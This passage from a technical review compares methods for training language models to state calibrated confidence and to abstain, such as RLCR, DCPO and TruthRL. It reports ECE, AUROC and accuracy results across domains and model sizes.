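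"Correct" in this test means that a token matches the reference summary, so a true statement in different words counts as an error. On XSum, accuracy rose only from 46.9% to 47.4%, while average confidence fell from 69.9% to 58.8%, so most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence overall. The result suggests that ranking likelihoods can reduce overconfidence in individual tokens, but it provides little evidence about whether a model is more confident in its true claims than in its false ones.

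No published study seems to compare ECE on correctness with and without Cal-DPO's squared terms at a matched reward scale. Studies of ordinary DPO show only what happens without those terms. *Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data and measured confidence from token probabilities, including the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

| Qwen3-4B, seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
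|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO lowered ECE compared with the starting model, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy, but the model also became slightly worse at spotting its own errors.

*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports a larger change. Before DPO, a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when checking its work. Two versions trained with DPO flagged 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs. The trained versions were also more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

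A reward scale that perfectly matches annotators' preferences can still ruin the calibration of token probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 60% and its only rival 40%, and both probabilities are calibrated. Suppose also that 60% of annotators prefer the first answer. With β = 0.1, the policy that fits the true rewards exactly multiplies the odds of the first answer by 58. The answer's probability rises to 98.9%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. Developers who want calibrated confidence after preference training need a separate step for it, such as the fine-tuning in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

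### What recent papers mean by a calibrated reward

In 2026 papers, "calibration" often describes the reward model or judge rather than the model being trained. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) calls a reward model calibrated if people prefer 80% of the responses that it scores 0.8. *RewardUQ* (2026) and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) likewise compute expected calibration error (ECE) from predicted preferences. *SCRIBE* (2026) adjusts a judge's scores to reflect how often responses with each score led to success.

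*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. On responses sampled during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary token probabilities. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on 500 maths problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training with the reference answers (76.9%). Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge.

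Calibrating the judge does not by itself calibrate the trained model's confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, even a perfectly calibrated judge gives it an average reward of p, so the model has the same incentive to guess as under the binary correctness reward.

Other uses of "calibration" have less to do with confidence. Leng and colleagues use "reward calibration" for correcting reward models that favour confident responses. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), the same term means rescaling the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "calibrated value function" that stays the same when a constant is added to all rewards for a prompt. Cal-DPO does almost the opposite, since it penalizes a shift in the level of the implicit rewards.

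### A test for readers

To tell which meaning a paper intends, find the number it calls calibrated and check what that number is supposed to match.

| The number | What it should match | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probability that its own answer is correct | How often such answers are correct | Calibrated confidence |
| The likelihoods of competing responses | The order in which people rank them | Ranked likelihoods |
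| β log π/π₀ | The value of the true reward | Matched reward scale |
| A separate judge's or reward model's probability | How often responses are correct or preferred | Calibrated judge |

A quicker way to check whether a paper's calibration measure covers stated confidence is to suppose that the model replaced every "60% sure" with "95% sure" without changing its answers. If the measure would stay the same, it doesn't cover stated confidence.

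To interpret an ECE in a results table, readers need to know what it was calculated from. *TUR-DPO* (2026), for example, reports a lower ECE and Brier score for its method than for ordinary DPO, but it calculates both from verifier probabilities and judge confidence.

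## Whether learned calibration transfers to new domains

In tests on subjects outside the training data, calibration-trained models are usually also less overconfident. The evidence that their confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones is more mixed.

Three things could carry over to a new domain: the average level of confidence, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and the decision to abstain. Suppose a model learns to state about 60% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time, and then states 60% on all other questions too. On hard questions that it gets right 12% of the time, it is overconfident by 48 points. That is still a large improvement if it used to state 100%, but it is no better than before at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. ECE alone therefore can't show what transferred, so AUROC is needed as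 well.

### RLCR on unfamiliar datasets

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other datasets and their maths models on five. The table includes two versions of the separate classifier that evaluates the RLVR model's answers, one trained with the log score and one with the Brier score.

| Method | Trained on HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Trained on maths: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
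| Base model | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR + classifier (log) | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLVR + classifier (Brier) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR did best on both measures in both settings. However, the HotpotQA model's ECE rose from 0.03 in-domain to 0.21 out of domain, while its AUROC hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. Replacing the Brier score with the log score gave almost the same out-of-domain results, with an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.67.

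The results for individual datasets show where the calibration error comes from.

| Trained on HotpotQA | RLCR's accuracy | ECE: base | RLVR | RLCR | RLCR's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
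| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

RLCR's ECE was lowest on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to the 62% it had on HotpotQA. On CommonsenseQA it was underconfident, which made it worse calibrated than either model without calibration training. If its calibration errors within each dataset were mostly in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, an increase of 15 points, while its accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA.

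Calibration results from a single dataset can be misleading. The Brier-trained classifier had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA, far better than RLCR's, but 0.63 on GSM8K. It apparently assigned low confidence to answers on both datasets, but only SimpleQA was hard enough for most answers to be wrong.

The RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets, a sign of overconfidence that researchers can detect without reference answers.

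All these datasets consist of separate English questions with short answers. They don't test another language, the use of tools or a long conversation.

### Could a lower average confidence explain the gain?

Stating the same confidence for every question could explain most of RLCR's ECE result. A model with RLCR's accuracies that stated 62%, its accuracy on HotpotQA, for every question in all six datasets would have an average ECE of 0.24, the same as the log-trained classifier and slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Its Brier score would be 0.25, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

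The maths model does worse in this comparison. Always stating 73% confidence, which matches its accuracy on maths, would give an ECE of 0.29 and a Brier score of 0.30. RLCR improved on these only slightly, with 0.25 and 0.28. Always stating 50% would have given better scores than RLCR on both measures, at 0.20 and 0.25.

RLCR's transfer looks better when measured by AUROC. RLVR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on all six datasets, no better than giving every answer the same confidence. RLCR's 0.68 is an average of AUROCs computed within each dataset, so differences in difficulty between datasets can't have inflated it. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA therefore carried over some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

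Part of the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers may have been there without calibration training. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the RLVR model's token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, slightly higher than RLCR's stated confidence. RLCR may only have taught the model to state this information. On TriviaQA, however, the token probabilities were at chance, while RLCR's stated confidence reached 0.73.

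Lee and Lee trained their own RLCR models to compare with their method, RL-ARC, which adds a second confidence score for the reasoning. Their results, together with those from two further models that Damani and colleagues trained, show that RLCR lowers ECE much more reliably than it raises AUROC.

| Model and training data | Trained by | ECE: base | RLVR | RLCR | AUROC: base | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
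| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Lee and Lee | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Lee and Lee | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | Lee and Lee | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
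| Llama-8B, maths | Lee and Lee | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

In Lee and Lee's maths runs, RLCR left AUROC close to the untrained model's. Its benefit on Qwen3-8B was avoiding the drop from 0.65 to 0.55 that RLVR caused. Their HotpotQA run had an AUROC of only 0.57 on HotpotQA itself, compared with 0.69 for Damani and colleagues, so there was little discrimination to transfer. Lee and Lee sampled eight responses per question instead of 32 and used partly different test sets, and either could account for some of the gap.

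The shuffling experiment tests the overall level of confidence most directly. On unfamiliar datasets, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 after RL-ARC and 0.50 after RLVR. Shuffling RL-ARC's confidences among the questions raised its ECE only to 0.19, so about nine-tenths of the improvement over RLVR remained. The Brier score rose from 0.26 to 0.27. The experiment covered only RL-ARC, but RLCR had the same AUROC of 0.54 on these datasets, so shuffling would probably affect it similarly.

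*Rewarding Doubt* trained a model on open trivia questions and tested it on multiple-choice questions about common sense and medicine, so both the format and the subject changed. The calibration gains partly transferred, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues interpret as a sign of "general confidence awareness". An improvement in ECE can't establish that, because a model that had only learned to state lower confidence could also improve its ECE.

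### Why calibration might transfer

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than a classifier. First, the model reasons in writing about what could be wrong. Second, its accuracy keeps improving during training, so its confidence has to keep adjusting, which may make the learned behaviour more robust. Third, the same network produces the answer and the confidence, so the confidence can draw on the representations that produced the answer.

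The experiment tested only the effect of the written analysis, and the result on the six unfamiliar datasets matched the one on HotpotQA. Skipping the analysis raised RLCR's ECE from 0.21 to 0.26, while adding it to RLVR lowered ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward again accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. But without the analysis, RLCR's Brier score was 0.26, again about what a constant confidence would give.

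The fine-tuning warm-up, which gave the maths model better analyses to imitate, offers weaker support. It raised AUROC on unfamiliar datasets from 0.60 to 0.66 but lowered accuracy. A revised prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, but AUROC was then 0.62, so some of the apparent gain may have come from detecting errors that the warm-up had caused.

No experiment isolates the other two explanations, but some comparisons bear on them. Discrimination fell more for separate classifiers than for RLCR when the domain changed:

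| AUROC, in-domain → unfamiliar datasets | Classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA (log classifier) | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths (log classifier) | 0.78 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.72 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.76 → 0.66 |

This pattern fits both explanations, because a classifier is a separate network and learns from the responses of a finished model. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with RLVR first, then applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. This comes closer to separating the explanations, because the model used one network for both tasks but its accuracy was no longer improving much. On unfamiliar datasets its AUROC was 0.57 and its ECE 0.25, no better than the log classifier, so sharing a network was evidently not enough.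 But its AUROC was only 0.53 even on HotpotQA, so the training had failed before transfer was tested. A cleaner experiment would train a separate classifier alongside the changing model, on its latest responses. If that classifier transferred as well as RLCR, the moving target would be the better explanation.

### Abstaining on new sets of questions

A model can learn when to abstain in one domain and apply this in others, even if it never states a confidence. Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL on CRAG, so its results on the other three datasets show how well its abstention transfers. The table compares it with the binary-reward version, which almost never abstains. If TruthRL chose at random which questions to decline, it would be as accurate on the questions it answered as the binary version is overall.

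| Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved text | Abstained | Accuracy of answers given: binary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 24% | 60% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 21% | 60% | 68% |
| HotpotQA | 33% | 63% | 78% |
| MuSiQue | 69% | 26% | 49% |

TruthRL abstained far more often on MuSiQue, where the questions are hardest, and its remaining answers were more accurate on every dataset. So both how often it abstained and which questions it abstained on carried over to some extent. Transfer was weakest on Natural Questions. When the model answered from memory, it abstained on 45% of CRAG but only 25% of Natural Questions, although the binary version's accuracy was similar on the two, at 43% and 47%. The domains are also fairly close, since the questions in all four datasets have short factual answers.

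### Facts recalled from memory

He and colleagues tested RLEC, the method for following a threshold stated in the prompt, on a larger change of domain. They trained with it on maths and on HotpotQA questions with accompanying text, then tested on science exams and on two sets of questions about obscure facts with no accompanying text, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified. The table gives the average shortfall from the requested accuracy and the average score, where never answering scores 0.

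| 30-billion-parameter models | RLEC's accuracy without abstaining | Shortfall: RLVR | RLCR | RLEC | Score: RLVR | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 47% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.21 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 8% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.13 |

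Both calibration methods carried over to the science exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. On SimpleQA-Verified, all three models fell equally far short of the requested accuracy. RLEC's better score means that it declined many more questions, so its tendency to abstain transferred, but almost none of its ability to choose which questions to decline did. Its shortfall of 0.368 implies that the answers it still gave were right about 9% of the time on average, hardly more than the 8.3% it got right when it answered everything.

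On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger RLCR model scored worse (−0.31) than the 4-billion-parameter one (−0.09), even though it answered more questions correctly. It must have assigned high confidence to many more of its errors.

He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions mostly reflect missing knowledge, so confidence can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. That may explain why RLEC's remaining answers were no more accurate, but not why the model kept giving them. If its confidence had reflected the missing knowledge, the model could have declined every question at every threshold above zero and earned a slightly positive score.

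## What calibration training costs in accuracy

Papers use "accuracy" for four different quantities, and calibration training can raise one of them while lowering another.

- **Forced accuracy** is the share of questions a model gets right when it has to answer all of them.
- **Accuracy on answered questions** leaves out the questions the model declined.
- **The correct share** counts right answers as a fraction of all questions, so declining a question lowers it as much as getting the question wrong.
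- **General ability** is forced accuracy on tasks unlike the training data, such as trivia after training on maths.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, a 50% chance on each of 30, and a 10% chance on each of the other 20. It answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Forced accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct share |
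|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 62 | 38 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 62% | 90% | 45% |

The model's underlying ability is the same in all three rows, but only forced accuracy shows that. These measures differ just as widely in real models. He et al.'s 4-billion-parameter RLEC model has a forced accuracy of 57%. With a stated threshold of 0.9, about 81% of the answers it gives are correct, but its correct share is about 41%.

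### Forced accuracy under RLCR

A model trained with RLCR answers every question, so its first three accuracies are equal. The first two rows of the table come from Damani and colleagues, and the other four come from Lee and Lee, who ran both methods themselves.

| Model and training data | In-domain: RLVR | RLCR | Unfamiliar datasets: base | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
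| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 45.4% | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% | 54.8% | 43.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% | 66.0% | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% | 52.1% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

Most of the in-domain losses are too small to mean much individually. With 1,000 test questions, the difference between two models' accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points (somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same questions), so the 0.9-point loss in the first row could easily be chance. In Lee and Lee's maths average, one problem on a 30-problem exam accounts for about 0.6 points, which is the entire loss on Qwen3-8B. But RLCR had lower accuracy in all six comparisons, and the 7.4-point loss on the Llama model is hard to dismiss, so RLCR probably does reduce in-domain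 accuracy slightly.

RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, recovered part of the loss every time, from 0.1 points on Qwen3-8B to 4.6 on the Llama model.

On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR in four of the six comparisons. In three of those four, RLVR had lowered the model's accuracy from its starting level, and RLCR lowered it less.

The largest loss of general ability came when Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples before training it with RLCR on maths. In-domain accuracy stayed at 72.2%, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. RLCR without this warm-up reached 50.9% on the unfamiliar datasets, so the reward is probably not the cause. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

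He and colleagues compared forced accuracy on eight benchmarks. The table also shows the hardest of the maths tests, the 2024 AIME.

| | RLVR | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, all questions pooled | 58.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion parameters, AIME | 20.8% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| 30 billion parameters, all questions pooled | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| 30 billion parameters, AIME | 26.9% | 26.3% | 27.3% |

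Each model was trained once, so these figures don't show how much a second run would differ. RLEC's training also gave it some protection against losing forced accuracy, which is measured with a stated threshold of zero, because the training examples with that threshold used the binary correctness reward.

Other training choices can affect accuracy far more. When He and colleagues raised the 30-billion-parameter RLEC model's context limit from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy rose from 27.3% to 39.0%.

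The evidence that RLCR lengthens responses is stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model trained on HotpotQA wrote 300 tokens per response, compared with 142 for the RLVR model. When the RLCR model was told to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, it wrote 179 tokens and accuracy stayed at 56.5%, so the extra text improves calibration but not accuracy.

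### What abstaining models give up

Papers on abstention usually report the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. If this share falls, the model may have become less able, or it may only have declined questions it could have answered. The last column below tests the second explanation. It shows what share of the declined questions the abstaining model would have to get right to match the accuracy of the model trained with the binary reward.

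| Method and test | Correct: binary → abstention reward | Wrong: binary → abstention reward | Declined | Required accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, CRAG | 60.3% → 56.6% | 39.5% → 19.4% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, λ = 1, MATH | 88.6% → 87.6% | 11.4% → 6.3% | 6.1% | 16% |
| Reinforced Hesitation, λ = 10, MATH | 88.6% → 62.9% | 11.4% → 2.8% | 34.4% | 75% |
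| KARL, Natural Questions | 56.3% → 42.7% | 43.7% → 16.7% | 40.6% | 33% |

In the first three rows, the required accuracy is below the threshold that the reward sets (0.5, 0.5 and 0.91). Declining such questions yields a higher expected reward than answering them, so these rows can be explained without any loss of ability. KARL's required accuracy of 33% is above its threshold of roughly 0.2, so that model either declined too many questions or lost some ability. Only a test without abstention would distinguish the two.

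Granite-3.3-2B, one of the models Jha and colleagues trained, declined 39% of maths problems and solved 35% after fine-tuning on randomly placed refusals and then reinforcement learning. So it was right on 57% of the problems it attempted, while the version that never abstained was right on 66% of all problems. Sensible abstention should have raised accuracy on attempted problems above 66%. The model must have become worse at maths, or declined problems that were easier than average.

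General ability gets less attention in these papers. Chen and colleagues tracked it and stopped training when a general benchmark score dropped too far. This limited the damage, but it also means their results can't show how much general ability would have been lost with longer training.

### The case for a real conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Let A be the model's success rate on a question, and c its average confidence over sampled responses. They assume that correct responses carry higher confidence than wrong ones. Making correct responses more likely then raises c as well as A. But if c is already above A, a calibration penalty pushes c down. Measured by how each step changes the model's output probabilities, the overlap between the two gradients is

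−(slope of the penalty in c) · Cov(a, q)

where the covariance is taken over the model's responses. The slope and the covariance are both positive, so the overlap is negative.

The derivation treats A as fixed when it computes the calibration gradient. But A rises too when correct responses become more likely. With the penalty (c − A)², including that change turns the overlap into

2(c − A) · [Var(a) − Cov(a, q)]

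The covariance equals A(1 − A) times the difference in average confidence between correct and wrong responses. Since Var(a) is A(1 − A) and that difference is at most 1, the covariance can't exceed Var(a), and the bracket is never negative. For an overconfident model, becoming more accurate narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model assigns confidence 0.9 to its correct responses and 0.8 to its wrong ones, and half the responses are correct. Average confidence is then 0.85 and accuracy is 0.5. If accuracy rises to 0.6, average confidence rises only to 0.86, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26. The proof therefore shows a conflict only when the calibration target stays fixed while the model improves.

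The paper's experiments are better evidence than its proof. Its method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward applies only to tokens before the marker, and a separate confidence reward only to tokens after it.

The confidence reward is −|q − T|. The target T is the average of the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of the question's eight samples, which is a steadier signal than a single outcome. If two of the eight samples are correct, T is 0.625 for a correct response and 0.125 for a wrong one.

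| | Accuracy: GRPO | RLCR | DCPO | ECE: RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, five maths tests | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, five maths tests | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five maths tests | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, three coding tests | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.19 | 0.17 |

RLCR lost 3 to 5 points of accuracy in every setting, while DCPO lost none and was at least as well calibrated. This is the strongest evidence that summing the correctness and calibration rewards can reduce accuracy.

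Part of the accuracy gap between GRPO and RLCR may come from the prompt. When Ma and colleagues asked the trained GRPO model to state its confidence, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, and the untrained model's fell from 49.0% to 46.4%. With the same prompt, RLCR is only 0.9 points behind GRPO. However, the GRPO model had not been trained on that format, whereas RLCR and DCPO both had, so the 4.3-point gap between RLCR and DCPO is the fairer comparison.

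Ma and colleagues also tested DCPO without separating the two rewards, so both acted on the whole response. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE doubled to 0.26.

Another DCPO experiment gives a rough idea of how much of this is noise. It varied how much the target T depends on the success rate and how much on the single outcome. Accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%, even though DCPO applies no confidence reward to the reasoning tokens. The change may have affected accuracy through the parameters that both parts of the response share, or the runs may have differed by chance. Either way, a single gap of 2 points is weak evidence, but four gaps of 3 to 5 points in the same direction are harder to attribute to noise.

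DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalizes the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and a target, which favors reporting the median of the targets. For a model that can't tell its correct responses from its wrong ones, that median is about 0.85 when p is 0.7 and about 0.15 when p is 0.3, so the stated confidence is more extreme than p. A squared distance would favor the mean of the targets, which is p. In practice, this exaggeration evidently did not keep DCPO from matching RLCR's calibration.

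### The optimum and the path to it

Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR's expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and reports its actual chance of being correct. A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence therefore never earns more on average than an honest attempt. The theorem can still be consistent with the results above, despite the apparent conflict, because it describes where training should end and doesn't address how quickly a model gets there.

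RLCR changes the strength of the learning signal. At confidence q, the reward for a correct answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, whereas under the binary reward the difference is always 1.

| Stated confidence | Correct minus wrong: RLCR | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

For an overconfident model, the Brier term therefore strengthens the push towards correct answers. The cost comes later, once the model has learned to state 10% on hard questions. A rare success on such a question then gets a fifth of the reinforcement that the binary reward would give it. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this effect when all the responses to a question state the same confidence.)

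This would explain why the largest losses in maths tend to appear on the hardest tests. In Ma and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-8B, RLCR scored 0.2 points below GRPO on MATH-500, but 9.7 points below it on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points below it on AIME 2025. These exams have so few problems that 9.7 points is about three of them. He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter RLCR model shows a similar pattern. It was 4.2 points more accurate than RLVR on MATH-500 and 4.6 points less accurate on the AIME.

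Slower learning also matters more in a short training run. Ma and colleagues trained for about 120 steps on maths, while He and colleagues trained for nearly 600 and found almost no overall loss of accuracy. The two groups used different data and versions of Qwen3, so training length is only one possible reason for the difference.

DCPO avoids the problem because its correctness signal never depends on the stated confidence. The drawback, in theory, is that the confidence reward can no longer influence which answer the model gives. The best answer is the same under DCPO and RLCR, but RLCR gives the model more reward for finding an answer it can be sure of, while DCPO rewards the answer only for being correct.

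### Restoring calibration after preference training

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* studies models that have already gone through RLHF or DPO. It measures their confidence on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities they give to the letters A to D. Preference training teaches a model to concentrate its probability on the preferred response. The paper argues that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

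The paper then asks how accurate a model can be without giving up calibration. It defines a target model as the most accurate one with an ECE of zero. The target's accuracy, say 60%, divides all models into two regimes:

- In the calibratable regime, at or below 60%, an ECE of zero is possible without any loss of accuracy. The paper also derives an upper bound on ECE of twice the distance to the target's accuracy for suitably trained models, so at 50% accuracy it would be at most 0.2.
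- In the non-calibratable regime, above 60%, ECE has to be greater than zero, and improving one quantity may cost some of the other.

The second regime follows from the definition. If 60% is the highest accuracy possible with perfect calibration, a more accurate model can't be perfectly calibrated. But if a model is right 70% of the time and always gives its chosen letter a probability of 99%, changing that to 70%, with 10% for each of the other letters, would calibrate its confidence in the chosen letter without changing any answers. A limit below 100% can therefore apply only to models that can't make this adjustment, so it reflects what fine-tuning can reach rather than a general law about accuracy and calibration.

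The paper finds that preference-trained models are usually in the calibratable regime. For these models, the remedy is ordinary fine-tuning on questions from the relevant subject. The loss is −log π(correct letter), the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. A second version also trains the model to predict the question text so that it learns more about the subject.

Too much of this fine-tuning can push a model into the non-calibratable regime. For that case, the paper adds a penalty on calibration error and alternates between two steps:

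1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's highest letter probability.
2. Compute the accuracy in each bin, then train the model on the correct letters while also pulling its probabilities towards that accuracy.

If the model is right on 65% of the questions in its 90% bin, for example, the second step pulls those probabilities down towards 65%. The added penalty uses the results from a whole bin, whereas RLCR and DCPO use a single response or a single question.

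Across several models and preference-training methods, ECE fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. The paper reports that the models kept or improved their language skills and knowledge. This fits the comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*, where supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-4B both the best accuracy and the lowest ECE. Ma and colleagues found the loss in accuracy when models wrote out their confidence after a chain of reasoning, which neither of these results covers.

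### Larger models

The matched comparisons of RLVR and RLCR cover models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, though the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion for each token. The change in accuracy shows no consistent trend with model size. He et al. found a loss of 0.8 points at 4 billion parameters and a gain of 0.3 at 30 billion, while Ma et al. found losses of 3.9 points at 8 billion and 4.5 at 14 billion.

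Researchers have applied related methods to larger models. Wei and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to abstain, and Turtel and colleagues trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to forecast. In forecasting, though, the probability is the answer, so there is no separate accuracy for the training to reduce.

All these experiments use openly released models. They don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains its flagship models with a calibration reward, or how much that would reduce accuracy at such a scale.
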